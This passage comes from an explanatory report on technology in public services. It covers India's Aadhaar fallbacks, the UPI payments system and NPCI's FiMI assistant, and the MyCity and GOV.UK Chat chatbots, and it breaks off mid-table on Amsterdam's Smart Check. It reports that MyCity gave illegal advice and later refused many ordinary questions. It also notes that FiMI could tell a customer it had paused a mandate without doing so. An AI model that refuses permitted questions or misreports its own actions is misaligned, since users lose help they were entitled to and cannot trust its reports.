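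The fallback is often a one-time code. In the ration shops that Mudliar studied in rural Rajasthan, a customer who fails the fingerprint check three times has to give a code sent to the phone registered with her Aadhaar number. If she can't, she gets no food and may have to wait hours, sometimes up to a day, before she can try her fingerprint again. Some households have a single phone, which the main earner takes to work, and they have to keep paying for the number to stay active. Others send their children, whose fingerprints are easier to read, to the shop, and the children miss school.

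A code also needs a network connection, because the shop's machine has to send and check it. When the internet or a server is down, both methods fail. A fallback that works offline, such as a printed document and an official's signature, would help in these cases.

UIDAI has responded to fingerprint failures by promoting iris and face authentication and letting people update their records. About 22 million people did so voluntarily in 2018–19, and UIDAI charged them a fee. The auditors objected to the fee because UIDAI couldn't tell whether a failure was the resident's fault. Operators had sometimes stored poor fingerprints at enrolment, since the rules let them complete an enrolment after four failed captures. That rule kept people from being refused a number but made later failures more likely.

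UIDAI has also long used manual checks in deduplication. By March 2019 it had issued 8.9 million numbers after manual review and 1.11 billion through automatic matching. The auditors treated the manual cases as a sign that the suppliers' systems were flawed. But without manual review, many of the people whose cases were reviewed might have had no number, and any threshold will leave some cases for people to settle.

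Andhra Pradesh had different results from Jharkhand. Its biometric smartcards, which were separate from Aadhaar, had a manual override for failed matches. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) found, in a randomised rollout across 157 subdistricts and 19 million people, that the smartcards sped up payments and reduced corruption without reducing access to the programmes. The override may explain only part of the difference between the states, because they differed in other ways and Andhra Pradesh's scheme paid out money while Jharkhand's distributed grain. The same economists nevertheless put safeguards first among their five recommendations for biometric welfare systems.

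A dealer could use an override to claim rations for people who never came, which is the kind of fraud that authentication is meant to prevent. The state could require dealers to record every override and investigate shops with unusually many. The voice agents could also phone a sample of the households for which dealers used overrides and ask whether they received their grain.

India is requiring biometric authentication for some benefits while also allowing alternatives to it. *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory* (Burt, 2026) reports that households have needed biometric authentication to get subsidised cooking gas refills since 1 October 2026. Two weeks later, the social justice ministry issued a notification allowing alternative documents when people have no Aadhaar number or their biometrics fail, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar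 Ujala (2026). This protection will help only if the official or dealer who sees the failed match knows about the alternatives and has the authority to accept them.

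## UPI: fixed rules for transfers and a language model for complaints

India's main payment network, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), can move money with ordinary software, whereas Aadhaar needs neural networks to recognise a fingerprint. People use UPI to send money between bank accounts with a phone app. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs it, counted 24.72 billion transactions in November 2026, or about 824 million a day, worth a total of 31.13 trillion rupees, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). Most payments are small. IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026) reports that the average was 1,297 rupees in the first half of the year, when UPI carried 86.7% of India's payment transactions but only 9.6% of their value.

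NPCI also has its own language model, FiMI (Finance Model for India), which helps customers with complaints and recurring payments. UPI uses a rule-based system to transfer the money.

### One transfer, step by step

Suppose a customer pays a shop 500 rupees.

| Step | What happens | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The app looks up the shop's UPI address and shows the registered name | Fixed rule |
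| PIN check | The customer enters her PIN, and her bank checks it | Fixed rule |
| Fraud check | Her bank or NPCI can score the payment and decline it | Risk score and threshold |
| Debit | Her bank subtracts 500 rupees if her balance and limits allow it | Fixed rule |
| Credit | NPCI instructs the shop's bank to add 500 rupees | Fixed rule |
| Settlement | The banks pay each other the net amounts they owe | Fixed rule |
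| Complaint, if something fails | The customer asks where her money is | Language model, using fixed lookups |

Fixed rules can still be crude. *FST Pay* (2026) notes that UPI leaves spending rules for individual users to the payment apps, and that most banking apps cap spending only for the account as a whole.

A fraud score can be wrong about many payments and still be worth using, because the bank wants less fraud overall. The ledger, the record of who has how much, has to be right every time. If one bank subtracts 500 rupees and the other adds 50, then 450 rupees have vanished. Settlement depends on this too. Each bank's net position is what its customers received minus what they sent, and over all banks

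$$\sum_i (\text{received}_i - \text{sent}_i) = 0$$

Suppose customers of bank A send 900 rupees to bank B, B's customers send 600 to C, and C's customers send 400 to A. Then A owes 500 rupees, B is due 300 and C is due 200. If B recorded one of these payments differently, the amounts owed and due would no longer match, and someone would have to find the error.

The ledger also has to detect repeated requests. If the phone loses its connection and sends the same payment again, the bank must return the first result instead of taking another 500 rupees. An LLM that gives a different answer on a second run would be dangerous here, and it would add no benefit because ordinary software already subtracts perfectly. Even one mistake per million payments would mean 824 mistakes a day.

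Each transfer has one answer, but it may not come immediately. If the shop's bank doesn't reply in time, the customer may see that the money has left her account while the shop sees no payment. Fixed procedures resolve this later, but she will probably complain before they do.

### What the UPI Help Assistant does

NPCI launched FiMI in February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit. It powers the UPI Help Assistant, which began as a pilot (CIOL, 2026). Outlook Money's *UPI Help* reports that customers can reach the assistant through banks and DigiSaathi, a payments helpline, and that UPI apps will follow. NPCI's chief executive, Dilip Asbe, said it was serving more than a million users by June (The Next Web, *India’s payments chief says AI will drive UPI*, 2026).

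The assistant explains failed payments, takes complaints and manages mandates, which are standing permissions for a business to collect recurring payments. A menu could do some of this, and NPCI's *UPI Help Brand Guidelines* tell payment apps to list complaint reasons by transaction type, but the customer has to know which reason fits. NPCI's technical report *FiMI* (2026) found that people on social media describe payment problems in short, angry, misspelled messages, often in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Unlike a short rule, a language model can understand such messages.

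If a customer writes that she wants to stop paying her insurer, the assistant should work like this:

1. FiMI works out whether she wants to pause the mandate or end it for good.
2. It writes a structured request for her list of mandates. Ordinary software runs the request and returns the list.
3. If she has two policies with the insurer, FiMI asks which one she means.
4. It writes a second request, naming the action and the mandate.
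5. Ordinary software changes the mandate's status and returns the result, which FiMI puts into words.

FiMI has six main tools of this kind. Three only read records, and the other three pause, unpause or revoke a mandate. FiMI therefore can't edit a balance, but it can affect payments. Unpausing a mandate immediately restarts the scheduled deductions, and revoking one is irreversible.

### How NPCI trained and tested FiMI

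NPCI first gave a general-purpose model long written instructions. That version identified what customers wanted only about 70% of the time, and its answers often varied between runs. Any new feature meant rewriting the instructions.

NPCI then retrained Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model from a French company, in three stages. The first used 68 billion tokens of general text, mathematics, code and financial material, and the second used 18 billion tokens of instruction-following examples. The third used synthetic conversations, because a model trained on real customer messages might have leaked personal details. Another LLM wrote these conversations, guided by about 600 that staff had written. Automatic format checks and a third LLM cut the collection from 183,000 examples to 108,000.

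Training the model on the support examples alone damaged its other abilities. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 79% to about 12%, and NPCI had to mix general examples back in to raise it to 74%.

The final test used 1,076 conversations written by hand. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for calling the right tool with the right details.

| Task | Mistral, English | FiMI, English | Mistral, Hindi | FiMI, Hindi |
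|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a transaction | 88.9 | 93.5 | 85.6 | 92.6 |
| List all mandates | 83.8 | 94.7 | 67.9 | 93.4 |
| Fetch one mandate | 33.6 | 76.2 | 7.2 | 75.5 |
| Pause a mandate | 15.4 | 42.0 | 4.1 | 40.5 |
| Revoke a mandate | 33.3 | 77.4 | 14.6 | 76.7 |
| Unpause a mandate | 35.3 | 68.2 | 0.0 | 51.4 |

Retraining made little difference for looking up transactions in English but a big difference for mandates and for Hindi. FiMI is still much better at reading records than at changing them. Its F1 score for pausing mandates is 42.0, which is what 17 correct calls and 47 missed or wrong ones would give. If FiMI asks an unnecessary question and never pauses the mandate, the customer can try again, but if it pauses the wrong mandate, she may miss an insurance premium. The F1 score combines both kinds of error, so a bank can't tell from it how often FiMI would change something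 the customer wanted left alone.

The general-purpose models in NPCI's comparison are also old now. Current open-weight models would probably do much better without special training, so NPCI should repeat the test before assuming a specialised model is still worth the effort.

Better tests are becoming available. NPCI has also introduced two public benchmarks alongside FiMi Banking, a model for retail banks based on Google's Gemma. Retail Banker International reports that one benchmark has 799 scripted cases and scores safety, actions and responses separately. The other has 1,000 tasks in which a second model simulates the customer. A separate score for actions should be more useful to a bank than a single average, especially if it distinguishes harmless failures from unwanted changes.

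Training also improved safety scores. Without any instructions, the original model blocked none of the unsafe requests in NPCI's test, while FiMI blocked 39%. With brief instructions, FiMI's safety score was about 90%, while the original model's best score was 74%. NPCI concluded that it no longer needed a separate LLM to check each query. Removing that check saves time and money, but a 90% score is too low for FiMI to be the only safeguard on a mandate.

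### A payments foundation model with NVIDIA

NPCI is also planning a payments foundation model with the chip company NVIDIA, some of whose staff contributed to FiMI. If it resembles the models at Stripe and Revolut, it will learn from payment histories and return a score rather than text. It would then belong at the fraud check, which comes before the debit in the table of steps.

Asbe wants AI to find mules, the accounts criminals use to pass on stolen money. NPCI handles payments between customers of different banks, so its model could use links between accounts, which Revolut's model lacked.

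### Payments started by AI agents

An AI shopping agent does more than FiMI, because it chooses what to buy and then starts the payment. NPCI demonstrated such payments with Razorpay in 2025, but The Next Web reported in June 2026 that no wider rollout had followed. Asbe wants to be able to trace, if something goes wrong, the instructions and consent a user gave an agent. He is also cautious about voice. NPCI has offered payments by voice assistant since 2023, but few people use them, and he says voice models need to become more accurate first.

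Ordinary software can limit what an agent spends. UPI already lets a customer set aside a sum for one merchant, which can then collect it in several payments. A similar rule for an agent would allow a payment of $a$ rupees only if

$$s + a \le L$$

where $s$ is what the agent has already spent and $L$ is the customer's limit. The software would also check that she had approved the recipient and that her consent had not expired. With a limit of 2,000 rupees, an agent that misunderstood every instruction could lose her at most 2,000 rupees. This holds for any model, however unpredictable, provided the agent can't change the limit itself.

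The rule doesn't check whether the agent bought the right thing. If she asked for rice and the agent ordered lentils from an approved shop, the payment would pass every check. To settle the dispute, the payment company would need her original words as well as the limit she approved, because a summary written by the agent would only show how the agent interpreted her request.

*FST Pay* proposes a fixed safety gate of this kind for young people's payments. Parents could set its rules once and know in advance which payments it would refuse.

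### The FREE-AI framework and the rules that followed

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), set up a committee in December 2024 to propose a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence, or FREE-AI. The committee's *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework*, published in August 2025, covers the whole financial sector and contains seven principles and 26 recommendations.

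The RBI committee recommended that financial firms have board-approved AI policies, according to GRC Report's *India’s Central Bank Unveils Framework for Responsible AI in Finance*, along with audits and incident reports, according to KPMG's *RBI FREE-AI committee report on framework for responsible and ethical enablement* (2025). One of its principles is to keep people involved in decisions. The committee also wanted more AI, including models built in India, and a standing body to help connect AI safely to systems such as UPI, according to SSF Global's *RBI committee recommends AI framework for finance sector*. FiMI fits well with the aim of more AI, including Indian models.

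RBI has turned some of the committee's non-binding recommendations into more specific expectations. In June 2026 it published a draft framework that would let banks run an AI model only if they could shut it down immediately (Business Today, *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). In August its governor, Sanjay Malhotra, told bankers that the bank, not the algorithm, would be responsible for decisions (Raj, *RBI Governor on AI Adoption*, 2026).

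On 3 December RBI issued guidance on managing risks from models, including AI and models from outside suppliers. It calls for board-approved frameworks and independent validation of suppliers' models, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*. NPCI is not a bank, so the guidance may affect FiMI mainly through the banks that offer it, which would presumably have to get it independently validated as an outside supplier's model.

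Keeping the language model out of transfers makes it much easier to switch off. If NPCI switched off FiMI, customers would have to use menus or call their banks, but payments would continue. A fraud model is harder to switch off, because the bank would need a simpler one ready or would have to let more fraud through.

### When the assistant's mistake is a valid instruction

Keeping FiMI out of the ledger ensures that the banks' books balance, but a customer may still not get what she asked for, because the rule-based core carries out a mistaken request as reliably as a correct one. If FiMI revokes the mandate for her health insurance instead of her car insurance, the software will end that mandate and record a success. A misread payslip in the housing claim would cause the same problem.

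Each action therefore needs its own check outside the model.

| What the model does | If it makes a mistake | A check by ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Explains a failed payment | The customer waits for a refund that isn't coming | Show the recorded status beside the explanation |
| Pauses a mandate | A bill goes unpaid | Show the payee and amount, and ask her to confirm |
| Unpauses a mandate | Unwanted payments restart | The same, with the next payment date |
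| Revokes a mandate | She has to set it up again | The same, with her PIN |
| Starts a payment | Money goes to the wrong place | Her PIN, or an approved recipient and spending limit |

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) argues that a less capable model will do if surrounding systems supply the structure and verification it lacks. This works for anything software can check against a record, such as a payee or a limit. But only the customer can check whether a proposed change matches what she meant, and she may not read the screen carefully. Her PIN proves that she approved the change, but she may not have noticed which policy it was for. If FiMI proposed the wrong mandate 5% of the time and customers overlooked a fifth of those errors, 1% of changes would still be wrong.

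A confirmation screen also doesn't help when the model fails to call a tool. FiMI could tell a customer that it had paused a mandate without having sent the request, and the payment would go out as usual. NPCI penalised unsupported claims like this when it selected training examples, which should make them rarer. A safer design would let only the software that changes mandates notify customers of a change.

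With these checks, UPI can keep its rule-based core separate from the generative model around it even when an assistant changes mandates, because the customer still approves each change. The separation is weaker when an agent spends money by itself. Fixed rules limit the loss, but the model makes every choice within that limit, so the limit should start low.

For revocations, NPCI could let FiMI find the mandate and open the right page, and leave the customer to press the button. She would have to tap once more, but she would still get help in Hinglish, which the menu couldn't provide.

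## Government chatbots in New York and the United Kingdom

Unlike the UPI Help Assistant, a chatbot that answers questions from official web pages can't change anyone's records, but people still act on its answers. New York City shut down a chatbot of this kind in early 2026, after reporters found that it gave business owners illegal advice. In May the British government officially launched its own, GOV.UK Chat.

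### How a chatbot answers from official pages

An LLM relying only on its training data may give last year's benefit rates or another country's rules. GOV.UK Chat therefore uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant official passages and gives them to the LLM along with the question. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains the method, and DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official transparency record, describes the version tested in 2025 in more detail.

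1. In advance, software removes pages that are likely to contain personal data or are unsuitable for a chatbot. This leaves about 100,000 of GOV.UK's 700,000 pages. The software splits them at their headings into about 700,000 passages and turns each passage into an embedding, so passages with similar meanings get similar lists of numbers.
2. When a question arrives, a fixed rule looks for patterns such as card numbers and email addresses, and rejects the question if it finds one.
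3. An LLM sorts the question into a type, such as a greeting, a request for advice or something GOV.UK can answer. If the question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask the user to clarify it.
4. Software finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, giving extra weight to the more current and relevant types of document.
5. The LLM writes an answer, under instructions to use only those passages, and links to the pages they came from.
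6. Another LLM check blocks answers that give advice or fall short on tone or quality.

A mistake at any step can make the answer wrong. If the search found everything needed for 95% of questions, and the LLM used it correctly in 95% of those cases, only about 90% of answers would be right ($0.95 \times 0.95$). The final check also relies on an LLM, so it can miss errors.

### Search, decision trees and eligibility checkers

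No simple model can do everything a generative chatbot does, though older tools can do parts of the job. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) gives the example of a parent who writes that she has just had a baby and asks what help she can get. The answer has to combine guidance from the tax, pensions and education departments. A written rule would have to anticipate every way of asking, and a regression returns a number, which wouldn't answer her question.

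| Tool | What the user enters | What she gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A few words | A list of official pages | She has to find and combine the right passages |
| Decision tree | Choices from menus | A next step that staff wrote in advance | Her problem may not be on the menu |
| Eligibility checker | Answers to fixed questions, such as her income | A result calculated from the rules | It covers only the programmes that someone has coded |
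| Chatbot | A question in her own words | New text with links | The text may be wrong or incomplete |

Search compares better with chatbots than chatbot announcements usually suggest. According to DSIT, GOV.UK Chat was faster and easier than browsing the website in an early trial, but only comparable to GOV.UK's own search. Users found it a better starting point for exploring a topic because it draws on several pages at once. Its advantage is therefore likely to be greatest for people like the new parent, who don't know which schemes exist or what they are called.

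### MyCity's illegal advice

New York launched the MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to help business owners understand city rules. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that the chatbot answered that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. It also told shops that they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

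New York City added disclaimers to its chatbot, improved some answers and seemed to restrict which questions the chatbot would take. In March 2025 the city extended it to general city services.

The New York City Comptroller, the city's financial watchdog, tested the chatbot again for the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025), published on 30 December. The auditors asked whether a restaurant could leave its trash five feet from its property line. The chatbot replied that it had no information because it only covered New York City government topics. When they repeated the question, it gave a detailed answer.

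Small changes in wording, such as writing "nyc" instead of "NYC", could also change the chatbot's answers. It gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but gave a detailed one when the auditors changed the end to "for 5 year old kid". The auditors warned that this could particularly affect people with learning disabilities or limited English, who are among those a plain-language service should help most.

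Officials replied that generative AI isn't always consistent. Random sampling or rounding could explain why identical questions got different answers, but the auditors also suspected the city's updates to the underlying data.

The technology office had itself reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it left 23 unanswered, including one about who the mayor was and five about childcare. The 48 questions were not a random sample, so the true share of unanswered questions may be higher or lower than 48%. Still, the chatbot had gone from confidently giving illegal advice to refusing ordinary questions. Refusing is safer than giving bad advice, but a chatbot that often refuses is little more useful than a search box.

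In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said he would end it to save money. He put its cost at around half a million dollars, a tiny part of the city's $12 billion budget gap. The city had taken it down by 4 February.

### How New York counted accuracy

The technology office had defended the chatbot by claiming that over 95% of its answers were accurate each week, with almost no hallucinations (false or invented statements). The New York City Comptroller disputed the calculation because the office had divided accurate answers by the number of prompts "recorded" instead of the larger number of questions asked.

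Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, the system records 920, and 880 get an accurate answer. The accuracy rate is 95.7% of recorded questions but 88% of all questions asked. The auditors divided by all questions asked and found weekly rates between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The office had also left out answers it classed as "Room for Improvement", and its August report listed no inconsistent answers, although the auditors easily found some.

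The two sides also disagreed about user ratings. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions but left 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors reported this as 71% negative. The office preferred to divide the negative ratings by all of the chatbot's responses, which gave about 2.25%. That treats everyone who didn't leave a rating as satisfied. But the auditors' figure is weak evidence too, because only about 3% of questions received a rating, and annoyed people may be more likely to leave one.

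Neither dispute would have mattered much if the office had drawn a random sample of questions each month, asked experts to grade every answer, and counted refusals separately.

### A childcare form without an age check

The same audit describes a problem that could have been addressed without AI. Families had submitted 140,760 childcare applications through MyCity by October 2025, and officials found 65,369 of them (46%) ineligible. The online form did not check the child's age or the household's income. The auditors thought a basic check would have warned many applicants immediately and pointed them to other services. MyCity offered a self-screening tool, but applicants could skip it.

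The technology office objected that state rules make the local social services agency solely responsible for deciding eligibility, so MyCity couldn't make or assist those decisions. It added that software can't fully automate the rules because they have exceptions. For example, a child with special needs may qualify above the usual age limit, and a homeless family may qualify above the income limit.

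The auditors replied that the law doesn't prohibit a warning that leaves the applicant free to continue. (Their formal recommendation was less careful, since it suggested software that would "alert or prevent" ineligible applications.) A warning seems the better design:

> Your child is above the usual age limit. You may still qualify if your child has special needs. Do you want to continue?

Even a warning could put off some eligible families, so the city would have to measure how many gave up after seeing it. The audit doesn't break down the 65,369 applications by reason, so it's also unclear how many a check would have prevented. But they amount to roughly 2,000 a month, nearly twice the number of questions the chatbot was receiving. Two comparisons in an online form could have helped more people than the chatbot did, though they couldn't have answered questions such as where a restaurant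 should leave its trash.

### What 90% means for GOV.UK Chat

The British government tested its chatbot for much longer before releasing it. In its first trial, the answers fell short of GOV.UK's accuracy standard and included a few hallucinations, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Two larger pilots followed, in which 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web and 641 people asked 2,670 in the GOV.UK app.

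The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the first benchmark to 90% because of system changes and better underlying models. Experts and automated tools grade an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, so a true answer that omits part of what the user asked for can fail. The agency says inaccurate answers are often of this kind. The 10% inaccuracy rate therefore overstates how often the chatbot makes false statements, but the agency does not publish how many of these answers were false rather than incomplete.

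The chatbot answered 88% of the questions that were within its scope. If the 90% refers to the questions it answered, 1,000 such questions would produce:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Accurate answer | 792 |
| Inaccurate or incomplete answer | 88 |
| No answer | 120 |

Answers took 10.7 seconds on average because the more accurate models were slower. Among app users surveyed afterwards, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. That survey appears to have had only 45 respondents, so the figures would represent 33 and 29 people. The percentages are almost the same as in the first trial, when nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. Much better accuracy has not clearly made users more satisfied, perhaps because they can't tell which answers are wrong.

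The chatbot became available in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) states that performance matched the recent pilot but gives no figures. The app had 563,000 registered users at the time (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026), so only about 1.4% of them had tried the chatbot. In August the Government Digital Service still called it "experimental" in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).

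### Tests by tax advisers and researchers

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which helps people who can't afford a tax adviser, tried the chatbot on common tax questions in May. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers.

The chatbot correctly told a user who asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant having to file a tax return that the threshold was £10,000 and that other circumstances could matter. But it wrongly said that no capital gains tax would be due on giving a house to a sister. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so giving away a house that had gained £100,000 could lead to a tax bill even without any payment for it. The search might have picked out a passage about gifts between spouses, which are usually not taxed, but outsiders can't see which step failed.

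The third question was whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay the winter fuel payment, which helps older people with heating costs. The chatbot's answer began with "No". But repayment depends on total taxable income, and someone with a £33,000 pension and £3,000 of rental income would be over the £35,000 limit. The answer went on to suggest checking the threshold, but a person who stopped reading after the first line would miss this. An eligibility checker would avoid the mistake by asking for total taxable income.

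LITRG found the chatbot less accurate on tax than the official overall figure of 90%, though on a much smaller sample. Both findings could be right, because accuracy may vary by topic. For example, if a third of all questions were about tax and 80% of those answers were accurate, 95% accuracy on the rest would still give an average of 90%. Publishing accuracy for each topic would help users see where to be careful.

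*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, this one on general-purpose models. An LLM wrote 22,066 questions and reference answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages, imitating the way people ask for advice online. Eleven models then answered up to 7,355 of these questions from memory, without searching GOV.UK. The results help show what people risk when they ask an ordinary chatbot with search turned off, but they don't measure GOV.UK Chat.

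A smaller LLM split every answer into separate claims and checked each one against the model answer. If the model answer contains $K$ facts and the tested answer makes $\hat K$ claims, of which $S$ have support, the score is an F1, as in the Dutch contest on predicting births, but with

$$P = \frac{S}{\hat K}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right)$$

With 8 facts expected and 6 of 12 claims supported, $P$ is 0.5, $R$ is 0.75 and the score is 0.6. The table shows five of the models.

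| Model | Median score | Mean score | Extra claims per answer | Questions not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 14.2 | 0.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.92 | 0.87 | 16.6 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 6.7 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.82 | 5.4 | 0.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 5.7 | 1.4% |

The gap between the median and mean scores matters most for users. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored above 0.96, but the mean was 0.81, so the other half must have averaged about 0.64. A person who gets several excellent answers may trust the next one even if it is bad. The models also almost never declined to answer, whereas GOV.UK Chat leaves 12% of suitable questions unanswered.

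The scores may be too generous. Claude made about 17 more claims per answer than the model answers contained. If a model answer had 10 facts, Claude could score 0.87 only if the checking LLM accepted about 20 of Claude's 27 claims as supported by those facts. All the models tested are also now old.

Some of the errors would have been costly. The Open Data Institute, where Majithia works, reports that one model wrongly said a court order was needed to add a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Another told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. The fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same set of questions every day for ten weeks, and also found that several presented one UK nation's rules as if they applied everywhere. According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, most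 answers were reliable, but some gave outdated figures or changed from day to day.

GOV.UK Chat needs the same kind of repeated testing. Its developers list consistent answers among their six criteria, but their March results don't include how often the same question gets a different answer, which is the test MyCity failed. Officials can also change a chatbot's answers deliberately. The US federal chatbot on America.gov, launched on 29 September 2026, at first contradicted President Trump's false claim that he won the 2020 election. Within two days it had stopped answering some political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

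### Acting on a wrong answer about tax or benefits

GOV.UK Chat received about 300 questions a day in its first weeks, so it would have given at most 30 inaccurate or incomplete answers a day. The government hopes for far more use. Its launch announcement, *Millions to get faster easier access to government support*, mentions call centres that take around 100,000 calls a day and research suggesting that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. If 50,000 questions a day moved to the chatbot and accuracy stayed at 90%, 5,000 answers a day would be inaccurate or incomplete.

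Call centre staff also make mistakes, and people misread web pages, so a fair trial would give similar people the same problems, let some use the chatbot and others use search or the phone, and compare how many reached the right conclusion. In the web pilot's usability tests, 99 people each did five timed tasks. Those tests could have measured this, but the published results don't include it.

The direction of an error also matters. If the chatbot wrongly suggests that a woman qualifies for a benefit, she applies, is refused and loses some time. But if it wrongly suggests that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply. No official then makes a decision, so she has nothing to appeal and the government has no record of the mistake. DSIT lists no appeal process for GOV.UK Chat because, it says, the chatbot doesn't make decisions or assist with them. Graders should count false "no" answers about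 benefits separately because they are the errors least likely to be discovered.

Tax errors come to light later, and the taxpayer pays for them. LITRG points out that people remain responsible for following the rules whatever the chatbot answers, and advises them to take screenshots. Cohn (2026) similarly warns in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* that mistakes by the American tax agency's chatbots could lead people to file incorrect returns. A government that encourages people to use its chatbot could at least promise not to fine anyone who followed a saved answer in good faith.

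For now, the main safeguard is that the chatbot links to the pages it used, and *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) tells users to double-check answers there. This works well for a passport fee, which takes seconds to confirm, but less well for tax on the house given to a sister, because a person who has just read that no tax is due has little reason to read further. Checking also uses some of the time the chatbot saves.

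Combining the chatbot with simpler tools could avoid some errors. When a question depends on a few personal facts, such as total income or a child's age, the chatbot could identify the right scheme and open an eligibility checker, which would collect those facts and apply the published limits. The chatbot could then explain the result and any exceptions in plain language. Staff would have to write and update a checker for each scheme, so it makes sense to start with the benefits and taxes that people ask about most. The chatbot would still answer rarer questions itself, and it should state the conditions before giving a yes or no.

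## Simple systems that failed: Amsterdam's Smart Check and Robodebt

A short formula can still do great harm, even though it can't invent an answer as a chatbot can. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic to claim money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Amsterdam built Smart Check, a readable model for screening welfare applications, and tested it with unusual care, but abandoned it in 2023 because it flagged too many people and appeared to be biased.

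### How an explainable boosting machine works

Amsterdam's caseworkers screen every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to flag fewer people and be right more often.

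The city chose an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{15}(x_{15})$$

Here $p$ is the risk score, $b$ is a starting value, each $x_i$ is a fact about the applicant and $f_i$ is the curve for that fact. In a logistic regression every curve is a straight line. An EBM learns the shapes from past cases with boosted trees that take the variables in turn. Each tree uses only one variable, so all the trees for that variable add up to a single stepped curve that staff can plot. Ordinary boosted trees mix variables within a tree, so they can't be plotted this way. (An EBM can also include a few pairs of variables.)

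As an example with invented curves, suppose the starting value is 0.1. An applicant gets 0.5 for having four addresses on file, 0.2 for an earlier benefit, −0.3 for her assets and −0.1 for the other 12 facts together. Her total is 0.4, which gives a score of 0.60. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, so hers would go to an investigator. With only one address on file, worth −0.1 instead of 0.5, she would score 0.45 and not be flagged. Anyone with the plots can do this calculation, and Rudin counts such additive models as simple.

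The 15 variables came from records of people's home address, housing situation, previous benefits, assets and income, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register. They included the number of addresses on file, total assets and whether the person had applied for or received benefits before. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic background. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) gives the example of a school that removes nationality from its admissions model but keeps the postcode, and still admits hardly any foreign applicants.

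### Training labels and the 0.56 threshold

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether the case had been worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists, notes that the city admitted these labels were open to subjective interpretation. Even a model that predicted the labels perfectly would have reproduced any prejudice behind them.

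More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. This makes the scores too high. If 7% of new applications really deserve investigation, a score $p$ corresponds to a true probability $q$ given by

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{0.07/0.93}{0.50/0.50}$$

For a score of 0.56, $q$ is about 9%. To flag only people with a true probability above 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The calculation assumes that new cases resemble training cases with the same label, which is doubtful because somebody had already chosen to investigate the training cases. But the calculation still shows how a threshold that appears to mean "more likely than not" can flag people who have probably done nothing wrong.

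### Why fairness measures conflict

Lighthouse Reports published several error rates for the first version of Smart Check. The smallest whole numbers that fit those rates are:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 183 | 122 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 | 61 |
| Wrongly passed | 229 | 84 |
| Rightly passed | 344 | 78 |
| Total | 876 | 345 |

These counts give four measures of fairness, each of which calls the model fair if the two groups have the same rate.

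| Measure | What it divides | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Everyone flagged, by the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | People wrongly flagged, by the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
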